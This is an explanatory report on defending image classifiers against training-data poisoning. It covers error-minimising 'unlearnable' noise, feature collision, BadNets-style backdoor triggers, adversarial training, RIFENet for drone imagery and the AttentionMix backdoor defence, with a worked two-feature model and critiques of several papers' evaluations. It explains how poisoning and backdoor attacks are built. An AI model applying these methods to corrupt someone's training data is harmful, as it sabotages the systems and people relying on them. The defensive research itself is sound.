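# Main-feature enhancement as a defence against image poisoning

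## Image poisoning and the idea of strengthening main features

Image poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the pictures, and sometimes the labels, used to train an image classifier, in order to make the classifier misbehave. It differs from the better-known adversarial example, which is a picture altered to fool a model that has already been trained. Poisoning is older than deep learning. According to *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), Biggio and colleagues showed in 2012 that a single optimised training point could seriously disrupt a support vector machine, a simpler kind of classifier. Against deep networks, the alterations are often too faint for a person to notice. Some defenders discard the altered pictures, and others try to remove the alterations. A third approach is to strengthen the main features, which show what a picture depicts, so that the classifier learns from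 them despite the alteration.

### How a classifier learns from labelled images

An image classifier is a function that turns the pixels of an image into a score for each class, using many adjustable numbers called parameters. A developer trains it on labelled images. CIFAR-10, the collection used in most of the experiments below, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes that include birds, ships and cars. At each step, the training program takes a batch of images, computes a loss (a number that is high when the scores don't match the labels) and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower it. After dozens of passes through the training images, called epochs, the developer measures test accuracy, which is the share of unpoisoned test images that the model classifies correctly. ResNet-18, a standard network with eighteen layers, reaches about 95%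 on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%.

The loss falls when the model learns to respond to anything that correlates with the label, whether a bird's wing or a tint in the corner of the image. An image's main features are the properties that show its true class, such as the object's shape and parts. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in ordinary images. Poisoners create shortcuts deliberately, but others arise by accident. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) recalls a case in which a model failed to recognise cows when the grass behind them was gone.

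### Availability poisoning, targeted poisoning and backdoors

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. In availability poisoning, the attacker changes most or all of the training set to degrade the model as a whole, and succeeds if test accuracy collapses. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced error-minimising noise, the method most later work starts from. They trained a source model for a few steps, then adjusted the pixels of every picture to lower the model's loss on that picture, and alternated between the two until the model made almost no errors. A network later trained on these pictures reaches a loss close to zero very quickly. Because parameters change only while there is loss to reduce, they change little after that, and the network may learn little about what a bird looks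 like.

Huang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. This limit is the attacker's perturbation budget, and researchers commonly treat 8/255 as too small to see. The noise cut ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 19.9%. They made the noise using a ResNet-18, but it also worked on other networks, among which VGG-11, an older design, kept the highest accuracy at 29.0%.

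The effect of poisoning depends heavily on how much of the data the attacker can reach. When Huang and colleagues poisoned 80% of the pictures instead of all of them, ResNet-18 reached 86.9% accuracy, slightly more than the 84.3% it reached when trained on the clean 20% alone. When they poisoned 40%, accuracy fell by less than two points. However, the share of a class that is poisoned matters more than the share of the whole set. When they added noise to every bird picture and no others, the trained network could no longer recognise birds, but its performance on the other nine classes was largely unharmed. In a face recognition test, they poisoned the photographs of 50 people among more than 10,000, and the system later recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

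Targeted poisoning makes a model mislabel particular test pictures while it otherwise appears to work normally. Zhao and colleagues describe the feature-collision method (Poison Frogs), which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker slightly alters some training pictures of one class until the network's internal representation of them nearly matches that of a chosen picture from another class. The trained network then gives the chosen picture the wrong label. The attack's success depends only on how the network labels the chosen pictures. Many of the altered pictures may have no effect. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that when the attacker can make only limited changes, only some altered pictures can match the target closely enough to affect its label, and that these move away from the rest of their own class.

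A backdoor is a learned link between a planted pattern, called the trigger, and a label the attacker chooses. In BadNets, the 2017 attack by Gu and colleagues that Zhao and colleagues treat as the founding case, the attacker stamps a small pattern on a few training pictures and changes their labels to the target class. The trained model classifies ordinary pictures correctly but assigns any picture with the stamp to the target class. Measuring the attack's success therefore requires two numbers, which *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) defines for a two-class problem. Clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on unaltered inputs, averaged over both classes. The attack success rate is the probability that an input with the trigger gets the attacker's label. A good backdoor scores high on both, so a developer who looks only at test accuracy will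 not notice it.

BadNets changes labels, so a person looking through the data might notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. In clean-label poisoning, every label looks correct to a person. Error-minimising noise and feature collision are both clean-label, and some backdoors are too.

Poisoned datasets of the kind that Huang and colleagues made are called unlearnable examples. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* lists four other names for them, including "generalization attacks" and "delusive attacks". The names vary partly because only some of these researchers think of themselves as attackers.

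### The same method as protection

Huang and colleagues wanted to protect people whose photographs companies collect without asking. Yu and colleagues mention a firm that had gathered over three billion face images this way. Someone who adds error-minimising noise to her pictures before posting them poisons the training set of a firm that collects them, which from her point of view is a defence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, therefore call the owner who adds the noise the "protector" and the party who trains on the pictures the "adversary". Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, call a method for learning from such pictures an "attack", though they sometimes also call an earlier method of the same type a "defense".

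Both usages are reasonable, since the method is the same whether a hospital uses it to rescue a sabotaged collection of scans or a scraper uses it to override the wishes of the people in the photographs. Below, "attacker" means whoever alters the images and "defender" means whoever trains on them, without implying that either is in the right. Zhang and colleagues point out that an owner who adds noise to images cannot revise it after release, while the defender can take time to study it before choosing a response.

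### Why faint noise can outweigh a visible object

Yu and colleagues offered the explanation that most later work accepts for why a model learns from a change of eight brightness steps instead of from the bird in the picture. They separated the noise of several availability attacks from the pictures, gave each piece of noise the label of its picture, and tested how well a linear model (one that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results) could sort it. On the clean pictures, the linear model was right only 49.9% of the time, even on its own training data. On the noise, it was right 100% of the time for four of the five types and 91.5% for the fifth. The noise is therefore far easier to tell apart than the objects are, although the makers of the attacks had not aimed for simplicity and had used three quite different methods.

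To test whether simplicity causes the damage, Yu and colleagues also generated random patterns that a linear model can separate, without optimising them against any network, and added them to the pictures. These patterns did as much harm as the more elaborate attacks. They took seconds to produce for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* similarly uses only linear classifiers to build unlearnable data.

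*SoK* (2026), a survey, describes other shortcuts that can be made without a neural network. One method changes a pixel in each picture, another adds patterns in which a fixed rule determines each pixel value from its neighbours, and a third blurs the pictures with convolution filters. The blur is hard to describe simply as hidden noise, because it changes the appearance of the object itself.

A backdoor trigger is also a pattern that predicts a label, but Yu and colleagues note two differences. The noise in an availability attack is imperceptible, and the more advanced attacks perturb each picture differently, whereas one trigger typically serves for many pictures. A trigger also has to override the object only in the pictures that carry it, not across the whole training set.

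### Main-feature enhancement and its alternatives

If a model learns a planted pattern because it is easier to learn than the main features, a defender can try to strengthen those features. Main-feature enhancement is any change to the training images or training method that gives main features more weight in what the model learns. The phrase is a description, not an established name for a technique. AttentionMix, from *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2023), changes the images by mixing the regions to which a network responds most strongly. Adversarial training changes the method. For each training picture, it finds the small change that raises the model's loss most, then trains on the changed picture. This pushes the model towards features that small changes cannot overturn, and away from faint patterns.

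Adversarial training recovers much of the lost accuracy, and Huang and colleagues report that it raised test accuracy on their poisoned CIFAR-10 to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) countered this defence with noise designed to keep the loss low even under adversarial training. Dang and colleagues also object that training against larger changes reduces ordinary accuracy. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapted adversarial training to other kinds of poisoning and reports strong results.

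Filtering, by contrast, removes suspect pictures and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, the defence of Yang and colleagues drops examples during training if they would move the parameters in a direction that few others share. Filtering suits targeted poisoning and backdoors, where most of the set is clean, but it fails against a fully poisoned set because there are no clean pictures to keep. In the experiment with 80% poisoned data, a perfect filter would have left only the clean fifth, which gives 84.3% accuracy, slightly less than the network reached without a filter.

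Removal defences try to erase the planted pattern from each picture. Zhang and colleagues list compression and several kinds of purification, in which a second network reconstructs the picture, ideally without the noise. Diffusion models, the generators behind many image tools, can also do this. Ordinary transformations are often too weak. The best of the four data augmentations (random alterations of training pictures) that Huang and colleagues tried gave 58.5%. A defender can also mask the pattern with more noise. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) add to each picture the largest disturbance that leaves the model's performance intact, plus a random component. This is close to the opposite of enhancement, because it degrades everything the classifier can do without.

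These approaches overlap, as the method of Dang and colleagues shows. They first train a network on the poisoned set until it has learned the shortcut. Then they search among up to eighteen standard image operations for the combinations that raise this network's loss the most, on the assumption that whatever harms its performance must be disrupting the shortcut. To keep the search from raising the loss simply by destroying the object, they penalise changes to the pixels and changes to a separate ImageNet-trained network's representation of the picture. On CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, the method brought ResNet-18 to 80.0% accuracy, against 77.3% when they chose from the same operations at random. The method could be called removal, because the operations disrupt the planted pattern, or enhancement, because the penalties protect the main features and the aim is to make the network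 rely on them again.

### Four assumptions

Enhancement can work only if several conditions hold. One is that the poison lies outside the main features, since otherwise strengthening them would strengthen the poison too. The results of Yu and colleagues make this plausible for a large group of availability attacks, where the noise is a simple pattern laid over the object. It is also plausible for a trigger stamped in a corner. It is much less plausible for feature collision, which acts directly on the network's description of the object, and for some availability poisons, which carry real features of a class.

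The defender must also be able to find the main features in poisoned data. Nobody will mark the bird by hand in 50,000 pictures, and the obvious automatic method is to train a network and see what it responds to. However, a network trained on the poisoned set responds to the shortcut. Dang and colleagues rely on this when they use such a network to locate what to destroy, but it also makes the network a poor guide to what to preserve, so they use a network trained on ImageNet for that. This is sensible, but it assumes that the defender has a trustworthy source of features from elsewhere, and a defender with enough clean data of the right kind would have less need of the poisoned set.

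A defender can strengthen the main features only if they survive the poisoning in a form that the classifier can use. A perturbation budget of 8/255 guarantees that a picture of a bird still looks like a bird to a person. It guarantees less about the quantities a network computes, because adversarial examples show that changes of this size can move a network's internal features from one class to another.

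Last, the learner must come to rely on the main features once they are stronger. When Dang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on pictures altered by their own operations, it fitted the training data well, but its test accuracy stayed near 25%. Some of the randomly drawn combinations of operations left the shortcut usable, and the network kept using it. Test accuracy reached 80.0% only after they changed the training schedule so that, in the early epochs, the program drew several altered versions of each picture and trained on the one with the highest loss.

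### A two-feature example

This report's own small calculation shows how these assumptions affect the result. Suppose there are two classes, and each picture is described by two numbers, a main feature and a planted feature. The main feature averages +2 in one class and −2 in the other. The planted feature averages +8 and −8 respectively in the poisoned training set, and 0 in unpoisoned pictures. Both features have independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

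The best linear rule for data like these multiplies each feature by its mean divided by its variance, adds the two products and classifies by the sign of the sum. After training on the poisoned set, the weights are therefore 2 for the main feature and 8 for the planted one. In an ordinary test picture from the positive class, the main feature contributes 2 × 2 = 4 on average. The planted feature contributes nothing on average, but its noise is still multiplied by 8, so the variance of the sum is 2² + 8² = 68 and its standard deviation is about 8.25. The sum has the right sign with probability Φ(4 / 8.25) ≈ 68.6%, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

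In general, let a be the signal-to-noise ratio of the main feature (here 2) and b that of the poison (here 8). Test accuracy is then

Φ( a² / √(a² + b²) ),

provided the noise is the same in training and in testing. With b = 0 this reduces to Φ(a), or 97.7%, which matches the poison-free accuracy Φ(S) that Seddik and Seddik derive in a similar model, S being the distance of each class from the midpoint in units of noise.

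| Training data and treatment | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 97.7% |
| Planted feature at ±8 | 68.6% |
| Planted feature at ±8, main feature scaled up | 68.6% |
| Planted feature at ±8, main-feature noise halved in training and test images | 96.3% |
| Planted feature at ±8, main-feature noise halved in training images only | 92.1% |
| Main feature's training mean moved from +2 to −1, no planted feature | 2.3% |
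| The same shift, main-feature noise halved in training images | 2.3% |

Making the main feature more reliable helps the defender, but scaling it up does not. Halving the noise to 0.5 reduces the variance to 0.25 and raises the weight on the main feature from 2 to 8, equal to the weight on the planted feature. If the defender instead multiplies the main feature by ten, the mean becomes 20, but the noise becomes 10 and the variance 100, so the weight falls to 0.2 and the product of weight and feature is unchanged. Similarly, increasing the contrast of an object together with everything that makes it hard to recognise does not help the classifier.

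Accuracy also depends on whether the defender treats the test pictures in the same way. If the test pictures keep their original noise, the sum averages 16 with a variance of 64 + 64 = 128, which gives 92.1% accuracy. If the defender cleans them too, the variance drops to 16 + 64 = 80 and accuracy rises to 96.3%. The poison still lowers accuracy in that case, since the same cleaned feature would give over 99.9% without it.

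By the same formula, halving the planted signal from 8 to 4 without changing the main feature gives 81.4%, and removing the signal completely would restore 97.7%. Enhancement is therefore attractive mainly where removal is partial or unreliable.

The same weighting roughly explains why the attack of Huang and colleagues failed on partly clean data. If one picture in five is left unpoisoned, the planted feature's average in the training set drops only from 8 to 6.4, but its variance within each class rises from 1 to 11.24, because some pictures now have the pattern and others lack it. Its weight falls from 8 to about 0.57, and test accuracy returns to 97.3%.

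The analysis so far assumes that the poison is in a separate feature. An attacker could instead plant no feature and shift the main one, so that in training the positive class averages −1 instead of +2 and the negative class averages +1 instead of −2. The best rule on such data gives the main feature a negative weight, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures is Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Halving the noise in the training pictures makes the weight more negative but doesn't change any of the rule's answers. If the defender also halves the noise in the test pictures, enhancement strengthens a feature that the rule weights in the wrong direction, and accuracy falls to Φ(−4), or a few correct answers in a hundred thousand.

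### What the example leaves out

The linear rule in the example is the optimum, and the example doesn't show how a learner reaches it. Deep networks are trained in many small steps, and the order in which they learn features matters. Huang and colleagues found that when they added the same random noise to every picture in a class, the network learned something useful first, and a developer could keep it by stopping training at around the fifteenth epoch. With error-minimising noise, test accuracy stayed below 23% throughout training. The order of learning also matters for the scaling result, which holds only for a learner that reaches the optimum. Training in small steps tends to pick up large-scale features sooner, so scaling up the main feature might help a real network whose training is stopped early, or one that stops learning once its loss is near zero.

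The learner in the example also starts with its features already defined. Even under heavy poison, the linear rule keeps a weight of 2 on the main feature because that feature is already available. A deep network has to build its detectors for wings and hulls during training, and if the shortcut lowers the loss first, it may never build good ones. This may partly explain why ResNet-18 fell to 19.9%, not far above guessing, while the toy classifier stays well above its own guessing level of 50%. Real pictures also have many main features, some more reliable than others, and an attacker can disturb only some of them.

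Seddik and Seddik derived exactly how feature learning changes the trigger strength a backdoor needs in a simple model. The model is a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term, trained on two Gaussian classes after the attacker has shifted and relabelled a small fraction of one class. With a hundredth as many poisoned samples, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong if the neuron's features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the neuron can adapt them, because the required strength then grows with the fourth root of the reduction in samples. The adaptive case is idealised, since the neuron's feature is set to the direction most sensitive to the trigger. However, training found a direction reasonably close to that one, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image collections showed the same gap. For small poison fractions, a linear calculation therefore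 probably understates how easily a deep network will learn a planted pattern.

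## Feature enhancement in aerial image models and its forerunners

In the two-feature example, enhancement helped only when it made the main feature more reliable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*, tried to do this through network design. Their robust invariant feature enhancement network, RIFENet, labels drone photographs and has separate modules to strengthen texture, structure and large-scale context. It is probably the closest published match to main-feature enhancement as a defence against poisoning, although no poisoning defence seems to have that name. The closest match in wording is *Research on the Generation of Adversarial Samples* (Wang, Xu and Guan, 2023), which instead extracts an image's main features to suppress the neurons that help to recognise it, producing adversarial examples that fool more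 models.

Two earlier defences already contained much of the idea, and the RIFENet paper cites neither. Both dealt with images that an attacker alters after training.

### The Salient Feature Extractor

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish a salient feature, which relates to the true class, from a trivial feature, which can mislead the network. They define both using an ordinary picture, x, and the same picture after an attacker has altered it, x*. Let h(x) be the list of numbers that a trained network computes from x just before it chooses a class. The salient feature of x* is h(x), and its trivial feature is h(x*). For x, both features are h(x).

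To recover it, Chen and colleagues use paired generative adversarial networks. In such a network, a generator produces imitations and a discriminator tries to tell them from the real thing, and each improves by training against the other. The positive generator, PG, receives the feature h of a picture and learns to output the salient feature s by minimising

MSE(PG(h), s) + CE(D(PG(h)), 1).

MSE is the average squared difference between the output and the target. D is the discriminator's output, where 1 means "real", and CE is a penalty that shrinks as D approaches 1. A negative generator learns the trivial feature in the same way. The trivial feature, as defined above, always equals the input, so the negative generator only has to learn to copy. After training, the classifier uses the positive generator's output instead of the original feature. A small detector network also compares the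 two generators' outputs and flags pictures where they differ.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes, using eleven attacks. On average, the networks labelled about 90% of the altered pictures correctly. On unaltered pictures, accuracy fell by about one percentage point for five of the six networks and by nearly eight for the sixth, a VGG19 on ImageNet. Without the defence, the CIFAR-10 networks were about 99.9% accurate on unaltered pictures, well above the 95% that ResNet-18 reaches on test images, which suggests that some of the pictures came from the training set.

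None of these attacks altered the training data, and the method does not carry over easily to attacks that do. A defender with a poisoned training set has x* but not x, so there are no pairs to learn from. Also, if the network that computes h learned from fully poisoned pictures, h(x) is unreliable even for a clean photograph, and a perfect extractor would still recover a feature that leads to the wrong label.

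### The Defensive Feature Layer

In *Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks*, Hassanin, Radwan and colleagues (2020) present their method as a defence against data poisoning. They start from ResNet-50, a fifty-layer network that processes a picture in stages. Later stages lose image detail, so Hassanin and colleagues attach a deconvolutional block to each earlier stage. Each block maps features back towards the input, and they intend it to cancel the attacker's changes while keeping the detail. Their Defensive Feature Layer then joins the blocks' outputs to the output of the last stage.

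They also change the loss. Their Polarised Contrastive Loss includes the usual cross-entropy, which penalises wrong labels, and a term for the distance ‖f − w‖ between a picture's feature f and the centre w of its class. Minimising this distance packs each class tightly. Another term measures the distance from f to the centres of the other classes and the angle between centres, both of which should be large. The published formula adds this term to the loss, so minimising it would draw the classes together. The term should presumably have a minus sign.

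Hassanin and colleagues computed adversarial examples with three standard methods, FGSM, PGD and C&W. In one set of experiments, they trained on clean pictures and altered only the test pictures. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.01% for the plain ResNet-50 to 38.7%. In another, they also altered pictures during training, which they describe as poisoning the input samples. But this is adversarial training, a defence, and no attacker changed the training data. Accuracy under PGD reached 74.5%, compared with 0.0% for the plain ResNet-50.

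That 0.0% is odd, because adversarial training normally improves resistance to the attack used in training. Hassanin and colleagues say that very deep networks converge badly under adversarial training. If so, much of the gain may come from repairing a failed training run. The contrastive loss alone gave 70.5% and the layer alone 64.7%, so each seems to help. They do not report accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it is unknown whether the method reduces it.

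The difference between test-time alteration and poisoning matters especially for a contrastive loss. When images are altered only at test time, the network has already learned useful features from clean data, and the defender only needs to stop a small change from overriding them. A poisoner, however, influences which features the network learns. The contrastive loss rewards any feature that groups pictures with the same label and separates them from the rest, and in a fully poisoned set the planted pattern may do this better than the object does. The loss could therefore make the network rely more on the planted pattern, and Hassanin and colleagues ran no experiment that would reveal this.

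### Labelling pixels instead of whole images

RIFENet performs semantic segmentation, assigning a class to every pixel. Wang and colleagues used two collections of drone photographs of cities. UDD has 205 photographs and six classes, such as road, roof and vehicle. UAVid has 300 photographs and eight classes, including people and moving cars. For training they used 145 photographs from UDD and 210 from UAVid.

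They report mean pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labelled correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. A network that gave every pixel the same label would score 16.7% on UDD and 12.5% on UAVid. They also report mean intersection over union. For each class, this divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area they cover together, so spreading a label too widely also lowers the score.

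Results for segmentation may not hold for the classifiers discussed so far. A classifier gives each picture one label, so a faint pattern spread over the whole picture can predict it. A segmentation network labels the roads, roofs and trees in a drone photograph separately, and a uniform pattern cannot predict which label belongs where. The attacker has to make the pattern follow the outlines of the regions to plant a shortcut. Context from the whole photograph may therefore be fairly safe for a segmentation network to rely on, but the same emphasis on the whole picture could make the poison more effective in a CIFAR-10 classifier.

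### How RIFENet strengthens features

RIFENet's encoder, a standard network called VGG16, turns the photograph into a series of increasingly coarse feature maps. Each map records how strongly the network responds to various patterns at each position. The decoder then restores the resolution and labels every pixel. Wang and colleagues add modules for three kinds of features that they consider robust and invariant, meaning that poisoning should barely disturb them.

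One kind is texture, which they describe as locally irregular but globally regular and unaffected by rotation. The texture module splits each encoder map into two parts. It passes one part through attention gates, which multiply the values by learned weights. It passes the other through a Swin Transformer, which relates positions within small windows to one another, then shifts the windows so that information can cross their edges. The module then joins the two results.

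Structure, in their sense, means the contours and regions of objects. They argue that an attacker could disturb it only by reversing the gradient information of the original image. The structure module averages the feature map along its rows, along its columns and over the whole map, and turns these averages into weights between 0 and 1. If I is the incoming map and Z_X and Z_Y are the weights for the two directions, the output is

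I · Z_X · Z_Y.

A value stays mostly unchanged only where both weights are high. Neither weight can exceed 1, so the module strengthens a feature only relative to the others, by shrinking them more.

Global features relate each pixel to the rest of the photograph. Wang and colleagues argue that attackers struggle to corrupt such relations, and that a wrong label on one pixel would disturb many related pixels and so become noticeable during training. The global module first combines shallow maps, which hold spatial detail, with deep ones, which hold more information about what the objects are. It then computes a weighted average over all positions and adds it, after a linear transformation, to each position:

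C_i = x_i + w_v · Σ_j a_j x_j.

Here x_i is the feature at position i, the a_j are positive weights that sum to 1, and w_v is a learned matrix, so every pixel receives some information from the whole scene. In the decoder, a fusion module combines coarse and fine maps, again with learned weights.

The loss is

L_total = λ L_s + (1 − λ) Σ_c α_c L_c,

where c runs over the shallow, middle and deep encoder–decoder units, the α_c set their relative importance, and L_s scores the output that combines them. Each term compares the network's predictions with the supplied labels. Wang and colleagues also compute a loss at each level of the encoder–decoder, which is meant to speed up training.

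This loss does not distinguish a main feature from a planted one. The network learns its gates and weights by fitting the training set, including any poison, so if a planted pattern predicts the labels, the gates can learn to pass it on. The defence therefore depends on the architecture making such patterns hard to learn. Wang and colleagues give partly plausible reasons why it would, but do not measure how much poisoning changes texture, structure or global features. Their argument about texture looks weakest, because the availability attacks that set each pixel from its neighbours also plant a regular texture.

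Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, use examples of several attacks to learn features that stay the same across those attacks and keep the information needed for classification. Their method defends against images altered at test time. RIFENet does not need examples of attacks, but its designers have to guess in advance what an attacker will leave unchanged.

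### Results under six attacks

Wang and colleagues used six published poisoning attacks, and poisoned samples made up 30% of the training set. They assumed the attacker knew the network's structure and the training photographs. The clean-label attack is the feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues, and the transferable version is a later attack designed to work across networks. For comparison, they ran ten other segmentation networks, five convolutional and five transformer-based. The table gives mean pixel accuracy on UAVid for RIFENet and three of these networks. HFGNet is convolutional, and STUFormer and DSegFormer use transformers.

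| Attack | RIFENet | HFGNet | STUFormer | DSegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 83.7% | 78.3% | 85.4% |
| Clean-label | 81.7% | 31.8% | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| Back-gradient | 79.8% | 26.9% | 24.6% | 17.5% |
| Generative | 78.4% | 21.6% | 22.3% | 16.7% |
| Feature selection | 77.7% | 18.1% | 20.2% | 15.1% |
| Transferable clean-label | 75.8% | 14.1% | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Concealed poisoning | 76.9% | 16.3% | 18.3% | 14.0% |

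RIFENet lost between 6 and 12 points, while the other networks lost more than 50. The results on UDD are similar. Under the generative attack, RIFENet scored 83.1%, and the best of the five convolutional networks scored 25.9%. When Wang and colleagues raised the share of poison on UDD to 90%, the other networks fell to about 15% and RIFENet stayed above 70%. RIFENet also scored highest without poison, so there is no sign that the defence lowers its score on clean data.

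To see which modules mattered, they added them one at a time to SegNet, an older segmentation network, under the clean-label attack on UAVid. Accuracy rose from 11.5% to 25.9% with the texture module, then to 46.4% with the structure module, 75.4% with the global module and 83.7% with the fusion module. The global module brought the largest gain, but it might have brought less if they had added it earlier. They did not repeat the sequence on clean data, so part of the gain may reflect better segmentation in general.

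RIFENet loses a few points while the other networks collapse, and the gap is hard to explain. The others are ordinary segmentation models, not poisoning defences, but several have similar components. STUFormer, for example, combines a Swin Transformer with the same encoder–decoder design, and HFGNet uses attention to strengthen features. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues enlarged their small training set with random cropping, flipping, brightness changes and erasing, but ran the other networks with those networks' original settings, which may not have included the same alterations.

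They also leave out the most relevant competing methods. They criticise adversarial training because it adds computation and may fail against unknown attacks, and they cite *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* but do not test its method.

### Poisoned training pictures or altered test pictures?

A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues report their scores on "poisoning sample test sets", which suggests that they altered the test photographs as well as the training photographs. Their opening example also suggests this. They contrast HFGNet's 92.86% pixel accuracy when trained on clean photographs with 12.58% "on the poisoning samples". They say these samples fool the network into wrong predictions, which is how adversarial examples are ordinarily described.

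The size of the collapse also raises doubts. With 30% of UAVid's training set poisoned, about 147 clean photographs remain. In Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, poisoning 40% of the pictures lowered accuracy by less than two points. Segmentation and small datasets could behave differently, and an attack that corrupts labels can do more damage than one that leaves them unchanged. Even so, DSegFormer scored 8.2% under the transferable attack, below the 12.5% it would get by giving every pixel the same label. A network that had merely failed to learn should score close to 12.5%, so the lower score suggests that something pushed it towards wrong answers, as an altered test photograph would.

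Altered test pictures would even make sense for concealed poisoning, because that attack, according to its title, aims to reduce a network's robustness against adversarial samples. Such damage shows only when somebody alters the test pictures too.

If the test photographs were altered, the results reflect both how well a network learns the right features from poisoned data and how well it resists changes to a new photograph. RIFENet might be good at only one of these. Training every network on the poisoned set and scoring it on unaltered photographs would separate the two.

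The scores also vary more than the tables indicate. For DSegFormer under the transferable attack on UAVid, one table gives 14.9% and another 8.2% at the same poisoning rate. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments 20 times with random splits of the data, which may explain the difference, but they do not report the spread. This variation is far too small to explain RIFENet's lead, though smaller differences between networks mean little.

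RIFENet's background may explain why the two abilities are hard to separate. *Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*, published in *Remote Sensing* three months earlier, describes a method that uses modules for spatial meaning and object boundaries to counter patches placed in test images. Four of RIFENet's five designers had also built a network that used global features against adversarial examples in aerial photographs. Adapting such a design to defend against poisoning is reasonable but needs new evidence, because the network must now learn its robust features from data the attacker has changed.

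Wang and colleagues say that RIFENet resists both targeted and untargeted poisoning and suppresses hidden triggers, but they test it against only six attacks, all untargeted and none a backdoor. *Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation*, published in the same special issue, addresses backdoors and tries to filter out their triggers by extracting robust features.

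Even clear success against six attacks would not rule out failure against a seventh because, as Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless. They therefore analyse the whole space of attacks against a given defence. For a support vector machine with an idealised defence on two simple image datasets, they found that test error stayed at or below 4% even after an attacker added 30% poisoned data. RIFENet has no comparable guarantee, and a deep network with several attention modules would be much harder to analyse in this way.

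## AttentionMix: mixing the image regions a model attends to

RIFENet strengthens features through the design of the network, and its designers did not test it against a backdoor. AttentionMix was built specifically for backdoors and alters the training pictures. It blends the part of a picture to which a network responds most strongly with the same part of another picture. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* describes it as part of a larger defence that trains two networks and needs no pictures known to be clean. The defender controls the training but does not know the trigger, the target class or how many pictures are poisoned.

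### Two networks, one of them sacrificed

The defender trains the Victim network to learn the backdoor, so that it can serve as a detector. Pictures with a trigger share a pattern, and a network usually learns them faster than ordinary pictures. After one pass through the training set, it is already confident about many of them and still unsure about most of the rest. The designers measure this with entropy,

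e = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k. Entropy is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability. They rescale the values so that the lowest in the training set is 0 and the highest is 1, then treat pictures below a threshold as suspicious and the others as credible.

After the first epoch, the Victim trains only on suspicious pictures, so it becomes more sensitive to the trigger and learns little about the objects shown, such as birds or ships. On CIFAR-10, the entropy threshold falls from 1 to 0.2 over three epochs and then stays there. The designers chose 0.2 by fitting two bell curves to the entropies under two attacks with simple triggers, and used the same value for all other attacks.

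The Beneficiary is the network the defender keeps. For 100 epochs, it trains on credible pictures altered by AttentionMix, while the defender updates the Victim and sorts the pictures again every five epochs. The sorting can miss some poisoned pictures, and a strong attack needs only a few to create a backdoor. AttentionMix is meant to prevent this.

For another 100 epochs, the defender uses semi-supervised learning to train on the suspicious pictures as well, without their original labels. The new labels come from averaging the Beneficiary's predictions over several cropped and flipped copies of each picture. If the Beneficiary has learned the backdoor, however, it will assign poisoned pictures to the target class, and training on them will strengthen the backdoor. The defender therefore subtracts the Victim's predicted probabilities from each label and replaces negative results with zero.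 In the paper's example, the target class comes first. A poisoned picture labelled (1, 0, 0), for which the Victim predicts (0.7, 0.1, 0.1), gets the new label (0.3, 0, 0). An ordinary picture labelled (0, 1, 0), which the Victim wrongly scores as (0.4, 0.1, 0.3), gets (0, 0.9, 0). The defender adjusts the labels of credible pictures in the same way.

### How AttentionMix blends two pictures

AttentionMix starts from a network's final feature maps, F_1 to F_c. At each position, the attention map adds up the squares of their values:

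A′ = Σ_i |F_i|².

The map shows where the network responds strongly, regardless of which class the response favours. The defender enlarges the map to the size of the image and rescales its values to between 0 and 1, which gives A. The activation region is the set of pixels where A is at least 0.1, and the mask M is 1 inside this region and 0 outside it.

To combine pictures x₁ and x₂, the defender uses the activation region of x₁:

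x̃ = (1 − M₁) · x₁ + λ₂ M₁ · x₁ + λ₃ M₁ · x₂.

Outside the region, x₁ stays as it was. Inside, the two pictures are blended in proportions that depend on how much of each picture's attention falls there:

w₁ = sum(M₁ · A₁) / sum(A₁), w₂ = sum(M₁ · A₂) / sum(A₂),

λ₂ = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂), λ₃ = w₂ / (w₁ + w₂).

The conference version of *The Victim and The Beneficiary* prints sum(M₁) in the first numerator, which could make w₁ larger than 1. The later preprint has the product shown here. The label of the new picture is

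ỹ = (1 − w₁) · y₁ + w₁ · (λ₂ y₁ + λ₃ y₂).

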